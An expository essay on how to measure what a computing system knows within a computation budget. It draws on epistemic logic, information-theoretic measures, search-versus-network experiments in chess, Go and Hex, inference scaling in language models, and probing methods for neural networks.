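Newell accepted this kind of consequence, holding that an agent that has certain statements knows everything that can be inferred from them. He admitted that people plainly don't know all of this, and that philosophers had abandoned similar proposals for that reason. But he argued that the knowledge level is only an approximation, and often a poor one. It correctly predicts that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but it is poor at predicting what a person will know after a short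 look at a new set of mathematical axioms. Where it fails, we have to go down to the level of the program and follow the search that leads from the statements the agent has to its actions.

Logicians face the same problem, which they call logical omniscience. In the standard logic of knowledge, which dates back to work by Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. As Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994) describe in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, agents then know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. For example, if perfect play in chess leads to a draw, that follows from the rules alone, so under this definition anyone who knows the rules knows that chess is a draw. They also know a best move in every position.

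Halpern and colleagues recommend the standard logic for the designer of a computer network who wants to know what the messages received by one machine rule out, whether or not the machine ever infers this itself. The logic becomes a problem when the machine has to act on what it knows. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's complaint that computation makes no sense as an activity of an agent who already knows all the consequences of what it knows. A chess program with such knowledge, for example, would not need to search.

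### What the logical repairs give up

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, kept the omniscient notion but called it implicit belief. An agent implicitly believes everything that follows from its explicit beliefs, which are the ones it actually holds. Explicit beliefs obey a weaker logic. Levesque evaluated them in "situations", which can leave a statement undecided or make both it and its negation true. An agent can therefore explicitly believe $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" without explicitly believing $q$.

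In return, the logic is quick to compute with. For statements in a certain standard form, a program can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the statements' length) whether explicit belief in one implies explicit belief in another. Whenever the check succeeds, the second statement follows from the first. The check misses some statements that also follow, and the logic alone determines which ones, regardless of the agent's resources. A chess program that can search eight positions gets the same boundary between explicit and implicit belief as one that can search eight thousand, so we can't use this boundary to measure what the extra search contributes.

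Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) added awareness. At each moment the agent is aware of some set of statements, and it explicitly believes a statement if it implicitly believes it and is aware of it. On the most natural reading, awareness concerns concepts, so someone who has never heard of castling has no explicit beliefs about it. That reading doesn't help with the outcome of chess, because a beginner understands "White can force a win" but has no idea whether it's true.

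The formal definition also permits other readings, since the set may contain any statements. We could put "A loses to R" into it exactly when the program has found R. The verdicts would be right, but we would have used the search to choose the set's contents, so the logic would explain nothing. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes this general problem with awareness, which is that someone has to determine which statements an agent is aware of.

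Halpern and colleagues responded by putting the computation into the definition. They divide an agent's state into a local algorithm $\mathsf{A}$ and local data $\ell$. Given a statement $\varphi$ and the data, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that the agent is unable to compute whether it knows $\varphi$. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of $\varphi$ when

$$\mathsf{A}(\varphi, \ell) = \text{“Yes”}.$$

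In one of their examples, a naive blackjack player and an expert can see the same cards yet know different things, because the expert has a better algorithm for using them. In another, two people receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the key. Both implicitly know what the message says, but only the one with the key can compute it.

Halpern and colleagues note that in the encryption case we may count the key either as data or as part of the decryption algorithm. A network's weights allow the same choice. A programmer who can replace one file of weights with another will probably think of them as data, but relative to a chess position given as input, they are part of the algorithm. Halpern and colleagues think that the right division depends on the application, and they use it to separate knowing how, which belongs to the algorithm, from knowing that, which belongs to the data.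 So whether a game program's trained skill counts as know-how depends partly on whether we treat its weights as algorithm or data.

The definition requires the algorithm to be part of the agent's state at the time, which closes a loophole. For any statement, either an algorithm that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" will be right. An agent could run either, but that doesn't give it a way to tell whether it knows the statement, because it doesn't know which one to use. They also define an algorithm as sound if all its definite answers are correct, and acknowledge that without soundness they have defined a kind of belief.

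This freedom means that an agent may algorithmically know two statements without knowing their conjunction, or fail to know even the simplest logical truth. Riccardo Pucella observes in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting logical properties unless we restrict the algorithms. One restriction Pucella considers is to algorithms that run in polynomial time, as a model of "feasible" explicit knowledge.

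Halpern and colleagues divide a system's history into rounds and assume that the local algorithm finishes within one round, however many machine instructions that takes. To model a longer computation, we have to spread it over successive states. For a searching program, we can do this by treating each search budget as a different algorithm. Let $\mathsf{A}_b$ search $b$ positions, then answer "Yes" to "A loses to R" if the tree contains that line with a value near −1, and "?" otherwise. In the two-move example, $\mathsf{A}_1$ and $\mathsf{A}_2$ answer "?", and $\mathsf{A}_3$ answers "Yes". These algorithms are not sound in general, because the value comes from a network that may be wrong about other positions.

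### Levels of effort

Klassen and colleagues give a logic that states the budget explicitly. They argue that one kind of explicit belief isn't enough, because the effort an agent should spend on a question depends on the context. They therefore use an infinite series of levels of belief. $B_k\alpha$ means that an agent asked about $\alpha$ can confirm it with at most $k$ units of effort.

The unit of effort here is a case split. Level 0 contains the statements the agent can derive from its information in a few simple steps. A statement belongs to level $k$ if, for some $p$, it belongs to level $k-1$ both when the agent assumes $p$ and when the agent assumes not-$p$.

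Suppose a program has two pieces of information about a chess position: "Black doesn't take the knight, or White wins" and "Black takes the knight, or White wins". Together they imply that White wins, but neither does alone, and "White wins" is not in level 0. To derive it, the program has to split on whether Black takes the knight. If Black does, White wins by the first statement, and if Black doesn't, White wins by the second. "White wins" is therefore in level 1.

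The split works much like the branching of a game tree at the opponent's reply, and $k$ is like the depth of the search. $k$ doesn't measure time, since $k$ nested splits can produce $2^k$ cases.

Two logically equivalent statements can lie in different levels, because the simple steps depend on how the statement is written. This may be acceptable in a theory of effort, since people also find some wordings of a puzzle harder than others, but it means that "knows $p$ at level 3" refers to a particular formulation of $p$. The logic also doesn't specify how large $k$ should be. Klassen and colleagues intend it to specify a reasoning service, which an agent would call after deciding how much effort the question deserves.

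### Probabilities that change through calculation

All of these logics give yes-or-no answers, but a search usually makes gradual progress. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a graded notion called dynamic probability.

Good's example was the millionth digit of pi. The digit is fixed, so an ideal reasoner would give the correct digit a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. Someone who hasn't done the calculation can still sensibly give each digit a probability of 0.1. Good allowed such probabilities, and allowed them to change through calculation alone, with no new evidence about the world. If $p$ is the present probability of the true answer, the information still missing is $-\log p$. With logarithms to base 2, the digit of pi starts with about 3.3 bits missing, and finishing the calculation brings that to zero.

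The numbers in a search tree change in a similar way. In the two-move example, the average for A drops when the search reaches R, although nothing on the board has moved. If a search raised a program's probability for the best move from 0.3 to 0.6, it would reduce the missing information from about 1.7 bits to 0.7. Visit shares aren't probabilities of this kind, so a program would have to convert them first. A network that gives a winning sacrifice a probability of 1% starts with about 6.6 bits missing. This scale distinguishes a system that is undecided from one that confidently prefers the wrong move, whereas "doesn't know" covers both.

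Under Good's approach, there is also value in an opening book, a stored list of good moves for the start of a game. Anyone who knows the rules of chess already implicitly knows everything in the book, but the book lets a player immediately give good moves a high probability that would otherwise take calculation to reach. It is therefore worth less to a program that would find the same moves in its normal thinking time.

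Dynamic probability has no rule for how much a given piece of calculation should change a probability. Two programs can examine the same positions and end with different probabilities, and checking their accuracy requires knowing the truth. Complete tables make this possible for chess endgames, but for a difficult middlegame the best available check may be a much longer search.

### Trading storage for time

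Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, compared two ways to play perfect chess. A program that searches to the end of the game would need only about 10,000 bits of storage, a little over a kilobyte, but it would take more than $10^{90}$ years. A table of the answers would respond almost immediately, but it would need between $10^{45}$ and $10^{50}$ bits. Both define exactly the same play, so they would count as equally knowledgeable if knowledge were measured by what they would eventually answer, even though only the table could supply a move in time to be useful.

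Another of Michie's examples, counting prime numbers, shows what lies between the extremes. Suppose we want to know how many primes there are below any given number up to a million. A short program can test the numbers one after another, which takes nearly a million tests for a question near the top of the range. A full table has a million entries and requires no tests. A compromise is to store the count at every thousandth number, which takes a thousand entries and leaves at most 999 tests for any question.

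If each program may run only 1,000 tests per question, the bare program can answer questions about numbers up to roughly 1,000, a thousandth of the range, whereas the program with a thousand stored counts can answer questions about the whole range. With a million tests per question, the two would do equally well. Once we fix a limit, we can measure how much each program knows by counting the questions it answers within that limit. The stored counts make a large difference at 1,000 tests, even though the bare program could have generated them all.

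Training a game network is similar, since the weights store part of the results of earlier searches in a form that one forward pass can use. No known chess program is both as small as Michie's searcher and as fast as the table, and hardness results for generalised games give some reason to doubt that one exists.

### Why mutual information gives computation no credit

Given Michie's comparison of bits with years, it might seem natural to measure knowledge with information theory. The usual tool is mutual information. The entropy $H(X)$ of an uncertain quantity $X$ is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to pin it down, and the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is

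$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

The mutual information between two things is how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Flint (2021) considered it in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, while trying to define in physical terms what it is for knowledge to accumulate in a region of the world. One of his counterexamples is a rock struck by light that has bounced off people and buildings. The light slightly disturbs the rock's electrons, so the rock comes to have a great deal of mutual information with human affairs.

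A later post, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021), compares go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the coming turn and plan how to take it. Another drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects itself and carries on, but it also saves all the data from its many sensors to a hard drive. The recording go-kart has more mutual information with the track than the planning one, but it never uses the recorded data to steer.

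This applies to more than go-karts. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on $Y$ can increase its mutual information with $X$. So anything a system computes from its recordings, including a model of the track, has at most as much mutual information with the track as the recordings do.

In chess, the position on the board and the rules determine which moves are best. So if $X$ is a randomly chosen position and $Y$ is its best move, $X$ has the maximum possible mutual information with $Y$ before the program starts, and a search of a billion positions adds none. Whether White can win from the starting position has the same answer in every possible situation, so the answer has zero entropy, and by this measure there seems never to have been anything to find out.

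A commenter on Flint's first post, duck_master, gives a more everyday example: waking up that morning with no idea what 384,384 × 20,201 was, then using a calculator and knowing that it was 7,764,941,184. The entropy of the product was zero both before and after the calculation.

Flint's explanation is that mutual information ignores whether anyone can use the information. He wants to be able to tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner has acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. He would worry if it had a working model, but not much if it had only stored some videos of people, though these might contain the data from which such knowledge could be built. He therefore looks for something both informative and ready for action.

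One way to test for this is to change the system's environment without warning. If we replace the right turn ahead with a left turn, the planning go-kart does worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has already committed to what it learned. The recording go-kart does just as well as before, because its recordings never influenced its driving. On this test, only the planning go-kart has knowledge of the turn.

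Flint himself found a counterexample. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, but it would be strange to say that the crew had learned nothing about the coast. The two-move program on a budget of three positions is similar, since it has the refutation in its tree and plays A regardless. Somebody could use either the map or the tree entry with very little further work. That suggests measuring what an observer with limited computation could get out of a state, whether or not the system acts on it.

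### Information for an observer with limited computation

Yilun Xu and colleagues did this in 2020 with a quantity they called V-information. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, which are the only ones the observer can use. A predictor takes $x$ and gives a probability to each possible $y$. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average value of $-\log p$ that any predictor in the set achieves, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the true $y$. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ be the same thing for predictors that don't see $x$. Then

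$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The averaged quantity has the same form as Good's missing information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the average is ordinary mutual information. A smaller set usually gives a smaller average, by an amount that depends on what its predictors can compute.

In a hypothetical collection of positions, either A or B is the only winning move, each in half of the cases. The mutual information between the position and the winning move is therefore 1 bit, whichever predictor is used. If the best predictor that uses a single forward pass can do no better than give each move a probability of 0.5, the position carries no V-information about the winning move for that predictor. If a predictor that can search 100 positions gives the winning move a probability of 0.9 every time, its average missing information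 is about 0.15 bits, so the position carries about 0.85 bits of V-information for that predictor.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can also increase through computation. If someone runs the search and gives its result to the observer with the single forward pass, that observer can read off the winning move. The information was already there in the ordinary sense, and the search made it usable. Similarly, an encrypted message has almost no usable information for a reader without the key, but a good deal once someone has decrypted it.

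*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi and colleagues (2026), takes a related approach to measuring what a learner with limited time can extract from data. Among the programs that run within the time limit, it picks the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever the program fails to predict. The program's length measures the structure the learner can pick up, and the rest looks like noise to the learner. The time limit makes a large difference for a good pseudorandom generator. A short program produces all of the generator's output, so an observer with unlimited time would find very little information in it, but a time-limited observer can't distinguish it from coin tosses.

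These measures average over many cases, so they suit a claim such as "this network knows a lot about endgames" better than one such as "this program knows that A loses to R". Somebody still has to choose a budget by picking the set of predictors or the time limit, but the notation now includes that choice, and anyone who quotes a figure has to say which observer it is for.

### Knowing *p* within budget *b*

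For single claims, the logics and the measures together suggest this wording. A system knows $p$ within budget $b$ if, given the question whether $p$ and up to $b$ units of run-time computation, it reaches $p$ in a form it can use, by a procedure that is reliable on similar questions with the same budget.

The reliability clause excludes trivial cases, such as a program that always answers "Yes". That program gets many questions right with no computation, but it also answers "Yes" when the answer is no. Because of this clause, we can't settle a claim about one position by looking at that position alone. A network may pick the right move in a single puzzle by luck, so we need to test it on other puzzles of the same sort. How similar they have to be is a matter of judgement, and the judgement is hard if the system is reliable on quiet positions and poor on sacrifices.

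The formula is also empty unless we give $b$ a specific value. A program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach every theorem its axioms allow, so it knows each of them within some budget. Leaving $b$ unspecified therefore returns us to Newell's knowledge level, where only missing information can prevent a system from knowing something.

A third way to make the formula trivial is to ignore search done outside the program. Suppose we ask the two-move program "does A lose to R?" and give it the position after both moves to evaluate. It needs only one forward pass to return −0.9, but we found R for it. When we ask only which move to play, it has to find R itself. Similarly, if we read out the answer with a second program that takes the network's outputs and does its own search, we must count that search in the budget. Newell made a related point about programmers: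 if rearranging a program's processes leads it to a move it could not have found before, the programmer has probably supplied some knowledge.

Leela solves more of the puzzles that its network gets wrong as its budget grows, and nothing in chess makes any one budget the right one. We can avoid choosing one by reporting the smallest budget that suffices. The two-move program needs a budget of three positions to record that A loses to R and six to play B. For a set of questions, we can report the success rate at several budgets, as Sandmann and colleagues did. People who disagree about whether Leela "really knows" a move can usually agree on these figures.

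The unit of computation also matters. Stockfish examined almost 900 times as many chess positions per second as AlphaZero, so giving the two programs equal time let them examine very unequal numbers of positions. If we count in seconds, we also have to accept that a program gains knowledge when its owner buys a faster computer. That is less absurd than it sounds if we want to predict what the program will do in tomorrow's match. Positions are the better unit for comparing what different weights contribute to the same search.

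A more technical problem is that "within" implies that a larger budget can only help. This is true of the levels of Klassen and colleagues, where anything that takes at most three units of effort also takes at most four, but it need not be true of a search guided by a fallible network. Such a search may find the right move, abandon it after a misleading evaluation, and return to it much later. It is then better to report the smallest budget after which the answer stays right, along with the largest budget anyone tried.

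The right computation budget depends on what the attribution is for. An opponent in a tournament should use the time the program will have for its move. Someone worried about what a system could work out in the wrong hands should consider the most computation anybody is likely to give it. Someone who wants to know what a game network's weights contribute without search has already chosen a budget of one forward pass.

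## Measuring what is left when the search is switched off

The simplest way to find out how much a program depends on run-time search is to run its network alone, then run the same weights with increasing search budgets and compare the results.

A game network can play "alone" in two ways because it has two outputs, a policy and a value. The first way is to play the move the policy output rates most probable, which takes a single forward pass. The second is to try every legal move and play the one that leads to the position with the best value. In chess this takes 20 to 30 forward passes, and it is a search one move deep, although researchers often call both methods "searchless".

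### What a rating gap means

Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating, a system from human chess. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so the scale is logarithmic.

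Jones (2021) notes in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that a rating has meaning only within a pool of players, because adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction. Jones also notes that the rating system assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings cannot predict results there.

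### AlphaGo Zero and move 37

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a well-known early comparison using AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from self-play and preceded AlphaZero. The full program played in a tournament with 5 seconds per move, as did the raw network, which simply chose the move its policy output rated most probable. The full program reached a rating of 5,185 and the raw network 3,055.

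The rating formula implies that the raw network would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. Nobody could check that by playing the two against each other. The ratings come from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength, and the figure depends on the formula holding over a very large rating gap.

The raw network was much closer in strength to an older program, AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, using search and 176 graphics processors. The raw network could expect to score about 37% against it. AlphaGo Zero therefore lost most of its strength without search, but its raw network was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan with search.

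People arguing about where AlphaGo's knowledge was often cite another figure from this period. In March 2016 an intermediate version, AlphaGo Lee, played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, the program's policy network gave the move a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000. This was an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move, because DeepMind had first trained the network to predict the moves of human experts. It did not measure how likely AlphaGo was to play the move or how good the move was.

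This figure therefore does not show that the network lacked information about the move's strength and that the search supplied it. AlphaGo also had a separate value network. Bailey notes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high average value in the search to overcome its low probability, and that this value came partly from the value network and partly from fast simulated games. To separate these contributions, one would have to run the value network alone on the positions after move 37 and after the alternatives. The same figure from AlphaGo Zero would mean something different, because its policy output predicts the program's own search rather than human play.

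### Exchanging training for search

Switching the search off compares one network at two amounts of search. Jones also varied the training, using Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair. The best snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, so that perfect play could be set at a rating of zero.

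Jones trained all the networks with searches of 64 positions, then tested snapshots for the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. As the search grew, each snapshot's rating rose along an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. Across snapshots, ten times as much training reduced the search needed for a given rating by a factor of about fifteen. At that rate, a network that needs 300 positions per move could reach the same rating with about 20 after ten times the training. The reduction stops at one position per move, the smallest possible search.

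Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that they could replace each other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it over all the positions that might arise.

Because more search can make up for less training, a rating alone can't show how much of a system's skill is in its network. A well-trained network with a small search tree can be as strong as a less-trained one with a large tree, and only switching off the search in both would show the difference. Even then, each network keeps what it learned from search during training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) distinguishes planning that supplies training targets from planning that chooses actions, and switching off search at test time removes only the second kind.

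### Chess without outer search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how strong a chess program can be without tree search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of how good a move was. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. The network predicts a value for every legal move and plays the move with the highest value.

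In a tournament among programs, the transformer had a rating of 2,299, and Stockfish had 2,711 at the time limit used to produce the training data. The transformer's expected score against Stockfish at that time limit is therefore about 9%. The transformer also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

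On Lichess, the same network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that the two pools of players may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

The network also had some help from search in these games. It sometimes failed to finish won games because several winning moves all received the highest possible value and it switched between them. When its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program therefore checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed the assessment, played Stockfish's choice. That search also counts towards the budget.

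Later networks are stronger and need less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another searchless transformer, trained with Stockfish 17 as the teacher. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues present an architecture for Leela Chess Zero that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adapts the connections between them to the position. They trained a network with 191 million weights on games that an earlier Leela network had played while searching 600 positions per move. The new network reached a rating of 2,374 using only its policy output, with about a fiftieth of the computation per move that the 270-million-weight transformer needed. It reached 2,466 using its value output.

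Monroe and colleagues fixed that transformer's rating at 2,299, its rating in the earlier tournament, so ratings from the two can be roughly compared. In the earlier tournament, AlphaZero was rated 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. A network that looks only one move ahead now plays at about the level that AlphaZero's network reached with a sizeable tree search.

### The same exchange in language models

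The data for language models are messier. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training computation and compared them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach a score of 0.70, the best models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while the best trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300, a 14-fold reduction. The post gives the reduction as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold. The 14-fold figure is close to Jones's, but probably by coincidence, since the models in each group differ in much besides training computation.

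A comparison within one family is cleaner. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, the larger trained with nine times the computation. Ruiloba Portilla ran both at three levels of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests models as agents, the smaller one gained more, so the trade-off between training and run-time computation differs between the two tasks.

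Toby Ord has argued for a bolder estimate, that 100 times more run-time computation improves performance as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the estimate relies on slopes from a few points on OpenAI charts that have no numbers on the computation axis. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* adds that run-time computation can be traded for training only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

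Another way to use run-time computation is to sample many answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 samples. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted scaling laws to 106 small models to find the best model for fixed training and sampling budgets. When they accounted for repeated sampling, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data than the usual rule recommends. The best model to train therefore depends on how much run-time computation is planned for it.

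This measure is generous because it counts a success even if nobody can tell which sample is right. To know the answer, a system must also be able to pick it out, which takes either more computation or a checker with its own knowledge. In a simplified mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra sampling beats extra training when the scoring of candidates is good and the task is easy, and that the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

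### Why the skill has no unique split

We can't conclude from such tests that a program's skill is, say, 60% weights and 40% search. A small table with invented ratings shows why.

| | Search of 1 position | Search of 800 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Strong network | 2,200 | 2,500 |

From the top left to the bottom right, the program gains 1,000 points. If we improve the network first, the better network adds 700 points and the search adds 300. If we add the search first, the search adds 800 and the better network adds only 200. The network's share of the gain is therefore 70% or 20%, depending on the order, and nothing about the finished program favours either order.

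The better network alone adds 700 points and the search alone adds 800, but together they add only 1,000, not 1,500. This is because the better network no longer makes many of the mistakes that the search would have corrected.

Real programs show the same pattern. Ruoss and colleagues rated AlphaZero and Leela both ways:

| | Policy output alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
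| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Leela's rating is 515 points higher than AlphaZero's without search and 388 points higher with it. That 127-point reduction is well above the stated errors of 16 to 25 points per rating, although the two programs differ in more than their weights. Monroe and colleagues found a larger reduction when they compared their network with an older Leela network of similar size. Their network was 278 points stronger with the policy output alone, but only 105 to 112 points stronger inside the full engine. These figures come from separate tournaments under different conditions, and about half the full-engine games were draws, which keeps ratings close together.

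Gains from a better model and from more search can also reinforce each other. On SciCode, extra tokens helped the larger gpt-oss model more. Similarly, in the theoretical model in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), more training changes how quickly repeated attempts lead to success. The two-move example is the extreme case. Finding R takes both the weights and the search, so whichever we add last seems to produce the whole gain.

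The problem lies partly in the rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, and gains that don't add on one scale may add on another. But changing the scale also changes the shares. In Ruoss and colleagues' ratings, the switch from AlphaZero to Leela accounts for 48% of the total gain if it comes first and 36% if it comes last. On their puzzles it accounts for 75% if it comes first and 9% if it comes last, because with search both programs are already close to 100%. We could invent a scale just to make the four numbers add exactly, but they would probably stop adding if we included a third network or budget.

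The Shapley value, a convention from game theory for dividing a joint gain, can still give each contributor a single figure. It averages what each one adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. In the invented table, the weights get $(700+200)/2 = 450$ points and the search gets $(300+800)/2 = 550$. The shares always sum to the total, and the rule treats the two contributors alike.

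But the average doesn't show how the network and the search interact. Suppose the strong network alone had a rating of 1,950 and the weak network with 800 positions had 2,050, with the other two entries unchanged. The gains would then add exactly, and the Shapley values would still be 450 and 550. Someone who saw only those two values couldn't tell whether removing the search from the finished program would lower its rating by 300 points, as in the first table, or by 550. The values also depend on which weak network is used as the starting point. Publishing all four ratings is more informative.

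### Where the test misleads

A network may do badly alone because its developers trained it to work with a search. If the policy output ranks the best move second with a probability of 30%, the search will soon examine that move, so the misranking does little harm unless the network plays without search. Ruoss and colleagues add that engine developers tune their networks for fast evaluation, possibly making them less accurate. A low rating without search therefore doesn't show how much knowledge a network of that size could hold. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to compute the right one, since search sometimes recovers answers that the network computes internally and then overrides.

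The choice of test positions can exaggerate how much search contributes. The puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues selected for Leela's mistakes are an extreme case. Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 puzzles that were not selected this way. On these, a Leela network's policy output alone solved 88.6%, and 400 simulations raised this to 99.6%.

Even an ordinary puzzle collection tends to favour search, because a puzzle has one clearly best line and often ends in checkmate, which a search can recognise exactly from the rules. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a Leela network without search on forced mates of different lengths. It solved 99.6% of the mates in one move, 89.0% of those in three and 70.7% of those in five. A test on common openings would instead overstate the network's ability, since many of those positions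 occur in its training data.

Ratings also average over very different positions. The 270-million-weight transformer and Leela's policy output had almost equal ratings, 2,299 and 2,292, but the transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles and Leela's policy output solved 88.6%. AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6%, nearly the same share as the transformer, but its rating was 171 points higher.

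A network with a high average can also fail in surprising ways. A success rate of 99.6% on 20,000 mates in one means about 80 misses. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White can mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%, so without search it plays the other capture and misses the mate. This failure could not be predicted from the network's rating or its average on mates in one.

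## Testing whether a concept is in the network or only in the search

Researchers use two tests to find out whether a network has learned a particular idea, which ratings can't show. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the idea in the network's activations. The other is a set of positions that only a player who can use the idea will win.

The bridge in Hex is a convenient idea to test. Two pieces of the same colour form a bridge if they don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Researchers who look for patterns like this in a network usually call them concepts.

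### Reading a concept from the activations

To build a probe for the bridge, one collects boards with and without a bridge, runs the network on each, and records the activations $z$ of one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and answers "bridge" if

$$w \cdot z + b > 0.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but leaves the network alone. The probe's score is the share of new boards that it classifies correctly.

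The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful classifier could work out from the raw board whether it contains a bridge, with no help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that an expressive enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. In the extreme case, the probe could run a search of its own. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. If it can detect a concept from the activations but not from the raw board, the network has done most of the computation needed to detect that concept.

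Even a linear probe can memorise, though, and Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

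Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high score is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

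Selectivity depends on the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using this control task. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a rather different problem from grammar. Low selectivity also does not prove that a concept is missing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, it means we cannot tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure or on something spurious.

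### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

A selective probe shows that a concept is easy to read from the activations, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, which found that probes can do well on properties that a model doesn't need for its task.

Amnesic probing is a more direct test, which deletes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Elazar and colleagues tried this in 2021 and found, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the information's importance for the task. The deletion has to remove all of the targeted information and leave unrelated information intact. Because any deletion may do some damage, Elazar and colleagues also ran a control, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural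 Training-State Equivalence* (2026), that deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions from the activations.

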